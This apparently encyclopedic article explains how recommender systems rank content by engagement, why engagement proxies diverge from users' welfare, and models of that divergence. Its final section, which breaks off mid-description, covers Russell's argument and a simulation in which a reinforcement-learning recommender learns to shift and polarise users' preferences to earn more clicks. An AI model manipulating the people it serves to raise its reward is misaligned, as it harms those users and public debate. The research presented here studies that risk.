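# Recommendation and search systems: what their designers intended and what they did to society

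## How a recommender ranks content, and what counts as an unintended effect

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user from a much larger collection. Such systems fill social media feeds, queue the next video on YouTube, build playlists on Spotify and pick the products on an online shop's front page. Search engines do a related job, but the user types a query, which narrows what the engine can sensibly return. A recommender usually has no query and works from whatever the platform has recorded about the user.

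The earliest systems relied on people's own ratings. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion network Usenet in the mid-1990s, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix also began with star ratings. But people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with researchers and platform staff. Designers turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product, and by the mid-2000s Google News was using each reader's click history to choose stories. Many later disputes about recommenders stem from this shift from asking for ratings to tracking behavior.

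Social media platforms adopted ranking late. Until 2016, Twitter showed posts from followed accounts almost purely in order, newest first, with no prediction involved. Instagram reported that before it introduced ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who cites that figure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), considers some form of ranking a practical necessity for a large platform, but there is much less agreement about what a platform should rank by.

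### The ranking pipeline

The big platforms assemble a feed in roughly the same steps. Moderation first removes items that break the rules. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose contributors included staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes the next step as a fast and fairly crude process that gathers candidates from what remains, typically a few hundred to a few thousand items. This step can be crude because it only selects items and doesn't have to rank them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced it through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. When a user opens X's main feed, the software collects about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. It finds the strangers' posts through models of the user's interests and past interactions.

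A machine-learning model then estimates, for every candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, hide it and so on. Narayanan describes the task as working out how similar users engaged with similar posts. The model relies mostly on past behaviour because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that a person who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over one in twenty. The predictions are better in aggregate, at identifying posts that will appeal to a great many people or to a small group with a shared taste.

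The software now has several probabilities for each post and needs one number to sort by. This number is the ranking score, and platforms usually compute it as a weighted sum:

score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose a user could see either of two posts. The model predicts that post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and that post B is less likely to get a like but more likely to get a reply.

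| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.01 = **0.11** | 0.10 + 0.15 = **0.25** |
| Post B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 + 0.04 = **0.07** | 0.03 + 0.60 = **0.63** |

Post A ranks first under equal weights but falls far behind when a reply counts fifteen times as much. The order flips once a reply is worth more than about 2.3 likes. The posts, the user and the accuracy of the predictions are the same in both columns. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish estimating how users will react, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes. Platforms often revise that judgement, and the weights they have used vary widely.

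Because the formula adds its terms together, one action can substitute for another at a fixed rate, so a post that will probably draw no replies can still reach the top on likes. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility", and they note that X kept the additive form when it updated its prediction model in January 2026. The formula can also account for disapproval. In the version Twitter released in 2023, the predicted chance that a user would mark a post "not interested" carried a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* counts this as a strength, because it let users teach the system what to leave out. Many platforms also use factors unrelated to clicks, such as the credibility of a source or a prediction of how the user would answer a survey question.

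Scores only partly determine what appears in a feed. Software reorders the top items so that one author or topic does not fill the screen, then inserts advertisements. Staff can also intervene. In a Knight First Amendment Institute paper comparing the feeds of five platforms, Laura Edelson and her co-authors cite leaked TikTok documents on "heating", a practice in which employees push chosen videos into the feed until they reach a set number of views. A video's popularity alone is therefore weak evidence of what the ranking formula favours.

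Platforms usually test a change to a recommender before releasing it to everyone. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary cycle. Designers have an idea, which may come from user research, marketing, a contract or a regulator. They try it on stored data, sometimes show it to a small group, and then run an A/B test, in which a random set of users gets the new version, the rest keep the old one, and the team compares clicks, time spent or purchases. Teams often add what Stray and colleagues call guardrails, numerical limits on how far a change may lower some other metric. If the new version improves one metric and worsens another, people inside the company negotiate.

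Random assignment makes the comparison trustworthy for whatever the team measures during the test. Narayanan identifies two kinds of effects that these tests miss. They miss slow effects because a platform makes countless changes in six months and can rarely keep a single test running that long. Facebook did so for notifications, and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Tests miss effects on society for a more basic reason. An A/B test assumes that what happens to one user does not depend on which version another user received. If a new ranking formula degrades public debate before an election, it does so for both groups, and the comparison shows no difference.

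Designers use predicted engagement to rank items and measured engagement to decide whether to launch a new ranking method. If engagement is the wrong metric, testing the new method will not reveal that.

### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

A company that runs a recommender wants revenue, and perhaps also contented users or a healthier public conversation. Its software can't rank posts directly by these goals, because nobody can trace how putting one post third in one person's feed affects revenue or public conversation. The software can instead use engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares, which can be measured within seconds for every item on the screen. TikTok's design makes this measurement unusually detailed. The app shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so the company learns how long each user watched each video.

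A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of the goal its designers care about. Platform engineers know they are using one. In a Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Edelson and her co-authors quote YouTube engineers who wrote that recommendation often involves "solving a surrogate problem" and applying the result to the real one.

Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, and often that was true. But ranking by clicks also promotes articles that are worse than their headlines. Partnership on AI attributes clickbait entirely to the difference between what users click and what they value. A better proxy reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. Many companies moved from clicks to dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page, which helps identify articles that people open and quickly leave.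 But Stray and colleagues point out that dwell time is also biased, because if older people read more slowly, it will overstate how satisfied they are.

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its common wording, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. In the usual example, test scores are a good guide to what pupils have learned until promotion depends on them and teachers begin to teach to the test.

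The law applies to recommenders in at least two ways. Publishers adapt by writing the kinds of headlines that the formula ranks highly. The measure can also fail when publishers change nothing, because sorting a huge stock of items by clicks and showing only the very top selects those whose clicks most overstate their value. Clicks can therefore be a decent proxy for value on average but a bad one at the top of the list, which is the part people see.

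### Whose intention, and how an outcome can miss it

Whether an effect is unintended depends on whose intentions are meant, and a recommender involves several groups. Engineers may raise the weight on replies because they want more conversation, while the executives who approve the change may care mainly that people open the app more often. Users want to hear from their friends or to be amused for ten minutes. The public, including people who have never opened the app, has a stake in the result but is not consulted. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that users take part almost entirely as test subjects, while designers decide what counts as a good recommendation.

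Edelson and her co-authors go further in their Knight First Amendment Institute paper and argue that feeds serve advertisers first and users second, since session length and return visits are the attention that platforms sell. This is surely part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because engagement also dominates recommendation at public-interest organisations such as the BBC, as Partnership on AI reports, and on services funded by subscriptions. No operator has any use for a recommender that nobody engages with.

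Users can have conflicting wishes. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, asks researchers to distinguish what people do, what they prefer and what they value, since clicks record only what they do. Many people report watching more television than they later approve of. When a platform gives such a person another episode, it satisfies one wish and frustrates another, but the viewing log records a success. The usual way to learn about the other wish is to ask the user. What users say they want or value, as opposed to what they click on, is called a stated preference.

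Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, grouped these difficulties under the name "recommender alignment problem", meaning the problem of aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. They adapted the idea from research on artificial intelligence, where the alignment problem is to make a system act on the values of the person or body it acts for. But a recommender acts for several parties who may want incompatible things, and Stray and colleagues concede that no single definition of value will work for all of them. They also describe how the industry handles bad outcomes. Designers notice and name a problem, such as clickbait, pay people to label examples, train a classifier on the labels, and adjust the ranking to show less of whatever the classifier detects. Stray and colleagues credit this procedure with real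 successes, but they object that it deals with one problem at a time, often after the problem has become widespread, and favours the problems that designers and their friends happen to notice.

An outcome can differ from what a system's designers intended in four ways, which call for different repairs. One is choosing the wrong target, as happened with clickbait. The model predicted clicks correctly, and a more accurate model would have made matters worse. Lerman refers to this pattern when she calls misalignment "functional, not intended": the system works as designed, but it was designed to optimize the wrong quantity.

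In other cases, the target is sound but the prediction or classification fails. A platform that wants to reduce harassment may train a classifier to detect abusive comments, but such classifiers sometimes label harmless remarks as abusive in ways that depend on the race or gender of the people involved. The company can keep its goal, but it needs better labels, a better model, or a person to check the results.

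A system can also meet a reasonable target and cause harm as a side effect. The clearest example in Stray and colleagues' paper is driving directions, which give drivers the fast route they asked for but send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Their other example is harder to classify. A company that switches from maximising clicks to maximising time in the app may reduce clickbait but, they suggest, increase addiction. The addiction is a side effect if the company meant only to keep people entertained, but if it meant to serve its users well, time in the app was the wrong target from the start. The classification depends on how broadly one defines the original intention, and companies seldom write theirs down in enough detail to settle it.

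The remaining possibility is that an outside party imposes a constraint. For example, a government may forbid certain material, so the platform ranks or removes items by a rule its designers would not have chosen. The outcome is not what the designers intended, though it may be exactly what the government intended. Improving the proxy or the model would not prevent this.

None of this covers an effect that the company foresaw and accepted. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys of its users to train models to sort posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world", and found that posts with a wide reach were more likely to be bad. The first version of the model suppressed objectionable posts but also led people to open the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one, as Narayanan recounts from leaked documents. Presumably no one at the company wanted the objectionable posts that the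 weaker version let through. But staff had measured the stronger version's effects and rejected it, and an effect that was foreseen and tolerated is not unintended in the full sense. An effect can also begin as an accident when a formula launches and become a choice if the company keeps the formula after someone reports the effect.

Deciding which description fits a given case takes evidence, and each kind of evidence has different uses. Researchers can prove mathematically that a proxy diverges from a goal under stated assumptions, but someone still has to show that a real platform meets those assumptions. Company records are the best guide to what staff intended and knew, though outsiders see only what a company publishes or an employee leaks. A case report can establish that a failure happened, but seldom how often such failures happen. In an audit, outsiders record what a deployed system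 shows to real or artificial users. This can demonstrate how the system behaves but, as Bekavac and Mayer stress, not why, and tests using artificial users with fixed tastes cannot show whether recommendations change anyone's mind. Published code can be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's 2025 code where they could trace the process no further because the company had left out a model, service, list or setting. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, a much larger release in August 2026 still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules. Surveys can capture stated preferences that clicks miss, but answers shift with the wording of the question and with people's wish to look good. Randomised experiments give the firmest evidence about causes, but only for the users and weeks they cover, and like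 A/B tests they miss effects that spread through a whole society. Comparing recommenders with chatbots trained on user approval can show whether a similar gap between proxy and goal opens in a quite different kind of system, which is evidence about how general the mechanism is but not about how much harm any particular feed has done.

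## Mathematical models of proxies that diverge from goals

In a mathematical model, researchers invent the users and decide how much each post is worth to them, which nobody can look up on a real platform. They can then calculate how much the users lose when software ranks posts by something else.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four variants, which often occur together.

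The *regressional* variant needs only a noisy proxy, and it is the reason that clicks overstate value most at the top of a list. Suppose an article's ranking score equals its true value to the reader plus some noise unrelated to that value. If value and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, then

expected value of an article with score s = s × var(value) / (var(value) + var(noise)) = s/2

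Value and noise have the same distribution and add up to the score, so by symmetry each accounts for half of it on average. An article that scores 4, for example, has an average value of 2.

This does little damage if every article is equally noisy, because the top-scoring article still has the highest expected value. The ranking goes wrong when some kinds of article are noisier than others. Suppose the variance of the noise equals the variance of the value for news, but is three times as large for celebrity gossip. A news article scoring 2 is then worth 1 on average, and a gossip article scoring 3 is worth only 0.75, yet the gossip ranks first. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, since a designer who knows how noisy each category is can use Bayes' rule to shrink the scores accordingly. But the correction cannot remove the noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant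 stress that the problem affects every inexact measure to some degree.

The distribution of the noise also matters. Heavy-tailed noise occasionally produces an enormous error, as when a misleading thumbnail draws a hundred times the usual clicks, while normal noise almost never does. The table compares normal noise with noise from a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, and keeps value normal with variance 1.

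| Score | Expected value if noise is normal | Expected value if noise is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 0.7 |
| 10 | 5 | about 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | about 0.1 |

In this example, true value practically never reaches 10 but heavy-tailed noise sometimes does, so a score of 10 is almost certainly due to noise. Beyond a modest level, a higher score suggests a lower true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines how badly optimizing the measure fails the goal. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and "strong" when it is harmful.

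If the noise in a score is unrelated to value, a ranker that takes every item above some score will pick items that are, on average, at least as valuable as items chosen at random. It can do worse than random only if the noise is related to value, as when a publisher spends on the headline what it saves on the reporting. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises this distinction without assuming that noise and value are independent.

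*Extremal* failures occur when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where anyone checked the proxy. Suppose a video service studies sessions of ten minutes to an hour and finds that people who watch longer report being happier. Its engineers then tune the ranker for watch time until some users watch for five hours, a length the study didn't cover. The engineers may have fitted too simple a curve to the ordinary sessions, or the relationship may change once people are losing sleep. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply as the system scales up.

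In the *causal* variant, someone changes the measure without changing the thing it measured. People who like a video tend to stay for another, so watch time is some evidence of liking. If the company switches on autoplay, watch time rises, though nobody likes the videos any better. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing grades, which teaches the pupils nothing.

The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own goals, such as a spammer who buys likes to raise a post's ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the platform's own rewards change what people do, as when publishers write headlines to suit the ranking formula. The name comes from a (possibly invented) story about colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

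### Proxies that leave things out

Many proxies omit part of what users value, whereas a noisy score reflects all of it, if inaccurately. Suppose a feed has room for 10 units of content, divided between gripping content g and informative content i. The mixture is worth √g + √i to users, so they want some of each, and the first units of either add the most value. The platform can measure only the value of the gripping content, so it maximises √g.

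| g | i | Proxy √g | True value √g + √i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The feed starts with too little gripping content, so adding more at first raises both the proxy and the true value to users. After g = 5 the proxy keeps rising while true value falls, and by g = 8 users have lost everything they gained. A platform that had checked the proxy against user satisfaction early on would have found that the two rose together.

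In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes and assume that people want more of each. Every attribute has a floor, and resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A designer gives the software a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the software raises the proxy as far as the limits allow. They proved that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the software could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the proxy could not yet have reached its maximum.

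An omitted attribute can reach its floor without disaster. In the feed above, the floor for informative content is zero, and users still get 3.16 when it is reached. A second theorem gives the conditions under which losses have no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition, but the second depends on the attribute. If informative content contributed ln(i) instead of √i to users' total, that total would fall without limit as i approached zero. Using the theorem to argue that engagement ranking is catastrophic therefore requires showing that an omitted attribute can get bad enough to outweigh everything else.

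Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The platform's true value is the sum of these four attributes, but the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. True value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Software that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The platform starts with a chronological or random order, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume is good for diversity and well-being. Whichever two attributes the designers choose to maximise, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops below its starting point.

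The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to stop the software from changing anything that the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the ten-unit feed, this prevents harm but also rules out any improvement, because holding informative content at 8 leaves gripping content at 2. Holding a long list of things constant is also hard when nobody has measured them.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. People build it from the attributes that matter most at the margin, let the software run briefly, then reassess which attributes matter most. In the feed, an extra unit of gripping content is worth more than an extra unit of informative content until g reaches 5, so they would stop there, at the best mixture. This works only if the software doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. If it might waste resources, the only safe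 policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But someone has to know how much each attribute matters at the margin, including those that were too hard to put in the proxy, such as community well-being, for which the platform lacked this measurement in the first place.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework to software whose objective includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies can still exist. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give some credit to a step on the way to the goal. In its main example, the step earns one-twentieth of the credit for the goal. But reaching the goal is followed by a long wait before the next opportunity, so the best policy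 under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate step forever. A film service could make the same mistake by giving a little credit for browsing the catalogue and a lot for enjoying a film. An evening of browsing might then earn more credit than an evening spent watching one good film.

### Users with an impulsive and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only objective is to make users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. The model deliberately excludes one explanation for why users regret their time online, which is that platforms put profit first.

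Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive self and a reflective self and scrolls through items one at a time. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, which they call the content's "span". Items are worth v on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's welfare as the user's own.

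A session therefore has two phases. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) items on average while the reflective self is interested, gaining v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the session going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

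If the second expression is negative, the reflective self does not open the app at all, and both quantities are zero. With v = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| Holds real interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| As hard to put down as users will accept | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |

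The changes in the second and third rows both lengthen sessions from two items to five, so a platform that measures session length can't distinguish them. But one more than doubles welfare, and the other reduces it by three-quarters. If p goes above 0.8, the user quits, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why someone who deletes an account in disgust may have been one of the platform's heaviest users.

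Moreish content can be good for people, since a video that grabs them may also be one they are glad to have seen. If v rose with p, as 3 + 2p, welfare would climb from 4 to 5 at p = 0.5, then fall to zero at about p = 0.88. Engagement would therefore be a good guide to welfare up to p = 0.5 and a bad one after that.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises welfare, the engaging content must be more moreish, or have a longer span but less value per item, or both. A series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second kind. They also prove that maximising engagement nearly maximises welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A platform can't tell from session length whether it meets those conditions, but it can ask users after a session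 how they feel about the time they spent, or insert a suggested break and see how many leave. It can also count visitors, because longer sessions among fewer people would be a warning.

### How much utility engagement ranking can lose

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) calculate the size of the loss in a model where users have no inner conflict. On every visit the platform offers two items, and the user takes one or neither. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone. A niche item is worth −1 to most people, but a small share f of users are fans who value it at (1 − f)/f, so its average value across all users is zero. Each option, including going elsewhere, also gets a random adjustment on each visit, and the user picks the option with the highest resulting value. Engagement is the number of visits on which the user takes an item, and utility is the total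 worth of what the user chose. Both sums give later visits less weight.

When few enough users are fans of niche items, the platform gets the most engagement by always offering two popular items, but it then never learns who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by offering one popular and one niche item, then returns to popular items for anyone whose choice does not suggest they are a fan. This policy never measures utility. Its results depend on the discount factor, the weight the platform gives to the next visit relative to the current one.

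| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that plans for the long term gives up almost no engagement, because the trial soon ends for users who dislike niche items, while fans benefit for as long as they stay. The two metrics diverge because engagement counts choices and ignores how much people enjoy them, so a fan who would have clicked on something anyway still produces only one click, however much they enjoy the item.

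The size of the gain depends on the assumption that as fans of a niche item become rarer, they enjoy it enough more to compensate. If fans are 1% of users, they value the item at 99, and if they are 0.1%, they value it at 999. If they valued it at a fixed 3 instead, the average gain would shrink towards zero as their share of users fell. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that did not know the distribution, and found the same pattern when few enough users liked the niche items. The 53% figure describes an invented population, and the better-supported lesson is that a recommender may be able to explore users' tastes with little loss of engagement.

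### Creators who adapt to the ranker

All these calculations treat the stock of content as fixed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) lets creators respond to the formula. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as clickbait headlines or offensive language. Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, but they make users worse off, whereas quality benefits them. The platform shows each user the most engaging post that the user would be willing to consume, and creators earn only when their posts are shown.

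Under the willingness condition, a creator who adds tricks must also add enough quality to keep the user from leaving, so if all users are alike, the posts with the most tricks also have the highest quality. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this correlation in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their feeds. They measured tricks by the author's apparent anger and quality by the number of favourites. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support because the correlations are small and favourites are themselves a form of engagement. The result is just as consistent with anger attracting favourites whatever the quality of the post.

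Making tricks harder lowers the average quality that users consume. Suppose a creator will put in at most one unit of effort to be shown, and a user demands one unit of quality for every unit of tricks. If tricks take no effort, the creator can put all their effort into quality. If a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, only two-thirds of the effort can go to quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform may improve its content by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game it. That advice assumes that creators compete so hard that they put in all the effort they can, and that users reliably reject content with too little quality for its tricks.

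Engagement ranking can also be worse for users than choosing posts at random. Suppose again that tricks take no effort, and that a post with neither tricks nor added quality is worth 1 to every user. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until users are barely willing to read, so users get zero. If the platform picks posts at random, creators gain nothing from tricks or quality, so they add neither and users get 1. If these plain posts were worth zero or less, both systems would leave users with zero. Engagement ranking can also beat random choice when users differ. Immorlica and colleagues construct such cases in a version based on watch time, with two types of user whose tolerance for tricks is not too far apart.

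In another result, ranking directly by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when users differ widely in what they tolerate, because engagement ranking leads each creator to aim at a small group and invest little. When users are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. Only field evidence can show which case applies to real creators.

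### Opinions that respond to the feed

A recommender may also change what its users think, and whether it gains by doing so is a separate question. Closed-loop models describe how opinions and recommendations influence each other. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) analyses a model in which each user's opinion on a topic is a number influenced by the opinions of people the user is connected to, the user's own underlying belief, the user's views on related topics, and the stance of whatever the platform recommends.

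The platform chooses recommendations to maximise engagement minus a set of penalties. Four of the penalties cover extreme opinions, opinions that drift from where they would have settled without a recommender, overly forceful recommendations, and recommendations far from the user's current view. A fifth, for showing connected users very different things, can be set to zero. Mariano and Frasca derive a limit on the weight of engagement relative to these penalties. If the first four each have a weight of 1, the limit is about 2.9. Below this limit, standard optimal control theory applies, and the best policy keeps opinions stable.

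Above the limit, that guarantee no longer holds, and Mariano and Frasca construct examples of what can happen. In one, a best policy exists but opinions still diverge. In another, policies can get arbitrarily close to the best possible score, but none reaches it. At the borderline, where some directions of opinion carry no penalty, the best policy can be to do nothing while opinions diverge. In the first and last cases, the software follows its formula perfectly, but the formula doesn't capture what its designers wanted.

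Whether a feed produces extremism or separate camps in these models depends largely on the equations the researchers chose. Mariano and Frasca define engagement as the user's opinion multiplied by the recommended stance, so an opinion of 2 matched with content at 2 earns 4, while an opinion of 1 matched just as closely earns only 1. This formula rewards extreme views, and because nothing in the model caps opinions or recommendations, opinions can grow without limit. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) instead confines opinions to a fixed range and defines satisfaction as closeness between the user's view and the content. A recommender that simply maximises satisfaction in this model leads creators to form clusters of opinion. Neither result is evidence about what a particular platform has done.

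### When users can leave or platforms compete

Users in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cannot leave the platform. Suppose instead that people using the ten-unit feed quit as soon as its value drops below 4, which happens when g passes 9, since √9 + √1 = 4. A platform that wants to keep them will stop at 9, so the value never falls to 3.16. Users still end up slightly worse off than the 4.24 they began with. A rival that offered the best mixture, an even split worth 4.47, would force the first platform to match it or lose everyone. But this works only if users can tell the two feeds apart and can switch freely, and switching is difficult on a social network when all their friends are on the old one.

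Kleinberg and colleagues' model already lets users stop using the app, which is why their welfare stops at zero instead of going negative. Better alternatives help further. If W rises from 1 to 2 in the earlier example, the longest session users will accept falls from six items to three. This protection requires the reflective self to predict correctly how long the impulsive self will keep scrolling. Someone who underestimates it would keep opening the app at a loss, and switching to a rival app that is just as hard to put down would not help.

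Users in Besbes and colleagues' model can decline both items on any visit, but they always return. If neglected fans of niche items left for good, ignoring them would reduce engagement too. With a discount factor of 0.99, trying out niche items reduces engagement by 0.12%, so a platform maximizing only engagement would still do it if these fans made up more than roughly 0.12% of its users. Much of the conflict between engagement and utility would then disappear, except for the very smallest groups.

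None of these models includes a second platform. Immorlica and colleagues remark only that engagement ranking may fail to keep users in a competitive market. Competition most threatens their comparison with random choice, because a rival that shuffled its posts would give users a utility of 1 instead of 0 and take all of them. No major platform has lost its audience to a shuffled feed, so either real creators do not push users to the point of being indifferent about leaving, or people find it much harder to leave than they do in the model.

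## Does a recommender gain by changing its users?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that recommenders can get more clicks by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing them things they already like. He reasoned that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the software learns to make users more extreme, though no engineer asked for this. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

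The argument holds only if several things are true. A feed must be able to change what people want, and the changed users must click more than they did before. The software must count those later clicks when it chooses what to show now, and its training must separate the feed's effect on users from everything else that makes people click. The political conclusion also requires users with extreme views to click the most, which Mariano and Frasca assumed in their formula for engagement.

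A user's predictability helps a recommender only when some item is almost sure to get a click. A user who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but never clicks. Suppose a reader wants left-wing articles on half of all days and right-wing articles on the other half, and the software can't tell which kind of day it is. Whatever it recommends has a 0.5 chance of a click. A partisan who wants left-wing articles nine days out of ten will click on a left-wing article with probability 0.9.

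### Why the planning horizon matters

Changing a user's tastes usually takes time, and the item that changes them may get fewer clicks at first. Suppose a neutral item gets a click with probability 0.5 in every round. An item that shifts the user's tastes gets a click with probability 0.4 in the first round, but afterwards the user clicks with probability 0.8.

| | Round 1 | Each of rounds 2–5 | Expected clicks over five rounds |
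|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Item that shifts the user | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Item that shifts the user and is popular at once | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

Given the first two items, a system that maximises clicks over five rounds shifts the user. A system that looks only one round ahead never shifts the user, because 0.5 is greater than 0.4. Looking two rounds ahead is enough to make the system shift the user, because 0.4 + 0.8 is greater than 0.5 + 0.5.

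The shift loses the recommender a tenth of a click in round one, so over four later rounds it produces a net gain only if it raises the chance of a click by more than 0.025 per round. Over 400 later rounds, any rise above 0.00025 per round would be enough. Over a long horizon, a recommender can therefore gain from very slight influences, which are also the hardest to detect in noisy data.

The last row of the table complicates Russell's argument. Even a system that looks only one round ahead will choose that item, and the user will change just as much. Finding that a feed has radicalised someone would therefore not show that the system gained from doing so.

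Ranking by the next click or the next few minutes of viewing is called myopic. Systems that optimise for longer-term results usually use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, records the rewards that follow and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have tested Russell's argument mainly by running such software on simulated users.

### A simulated recommender that polarises people

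In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) drew a causal diagram of the problem. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's later preferences, then to later clicks, and then to the system's reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can affect preferences in a way that raises its expected reward. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Tampering can be learnable without being exploited, since training may not teach a system to do it.

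In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one of five users, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes a partisan more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

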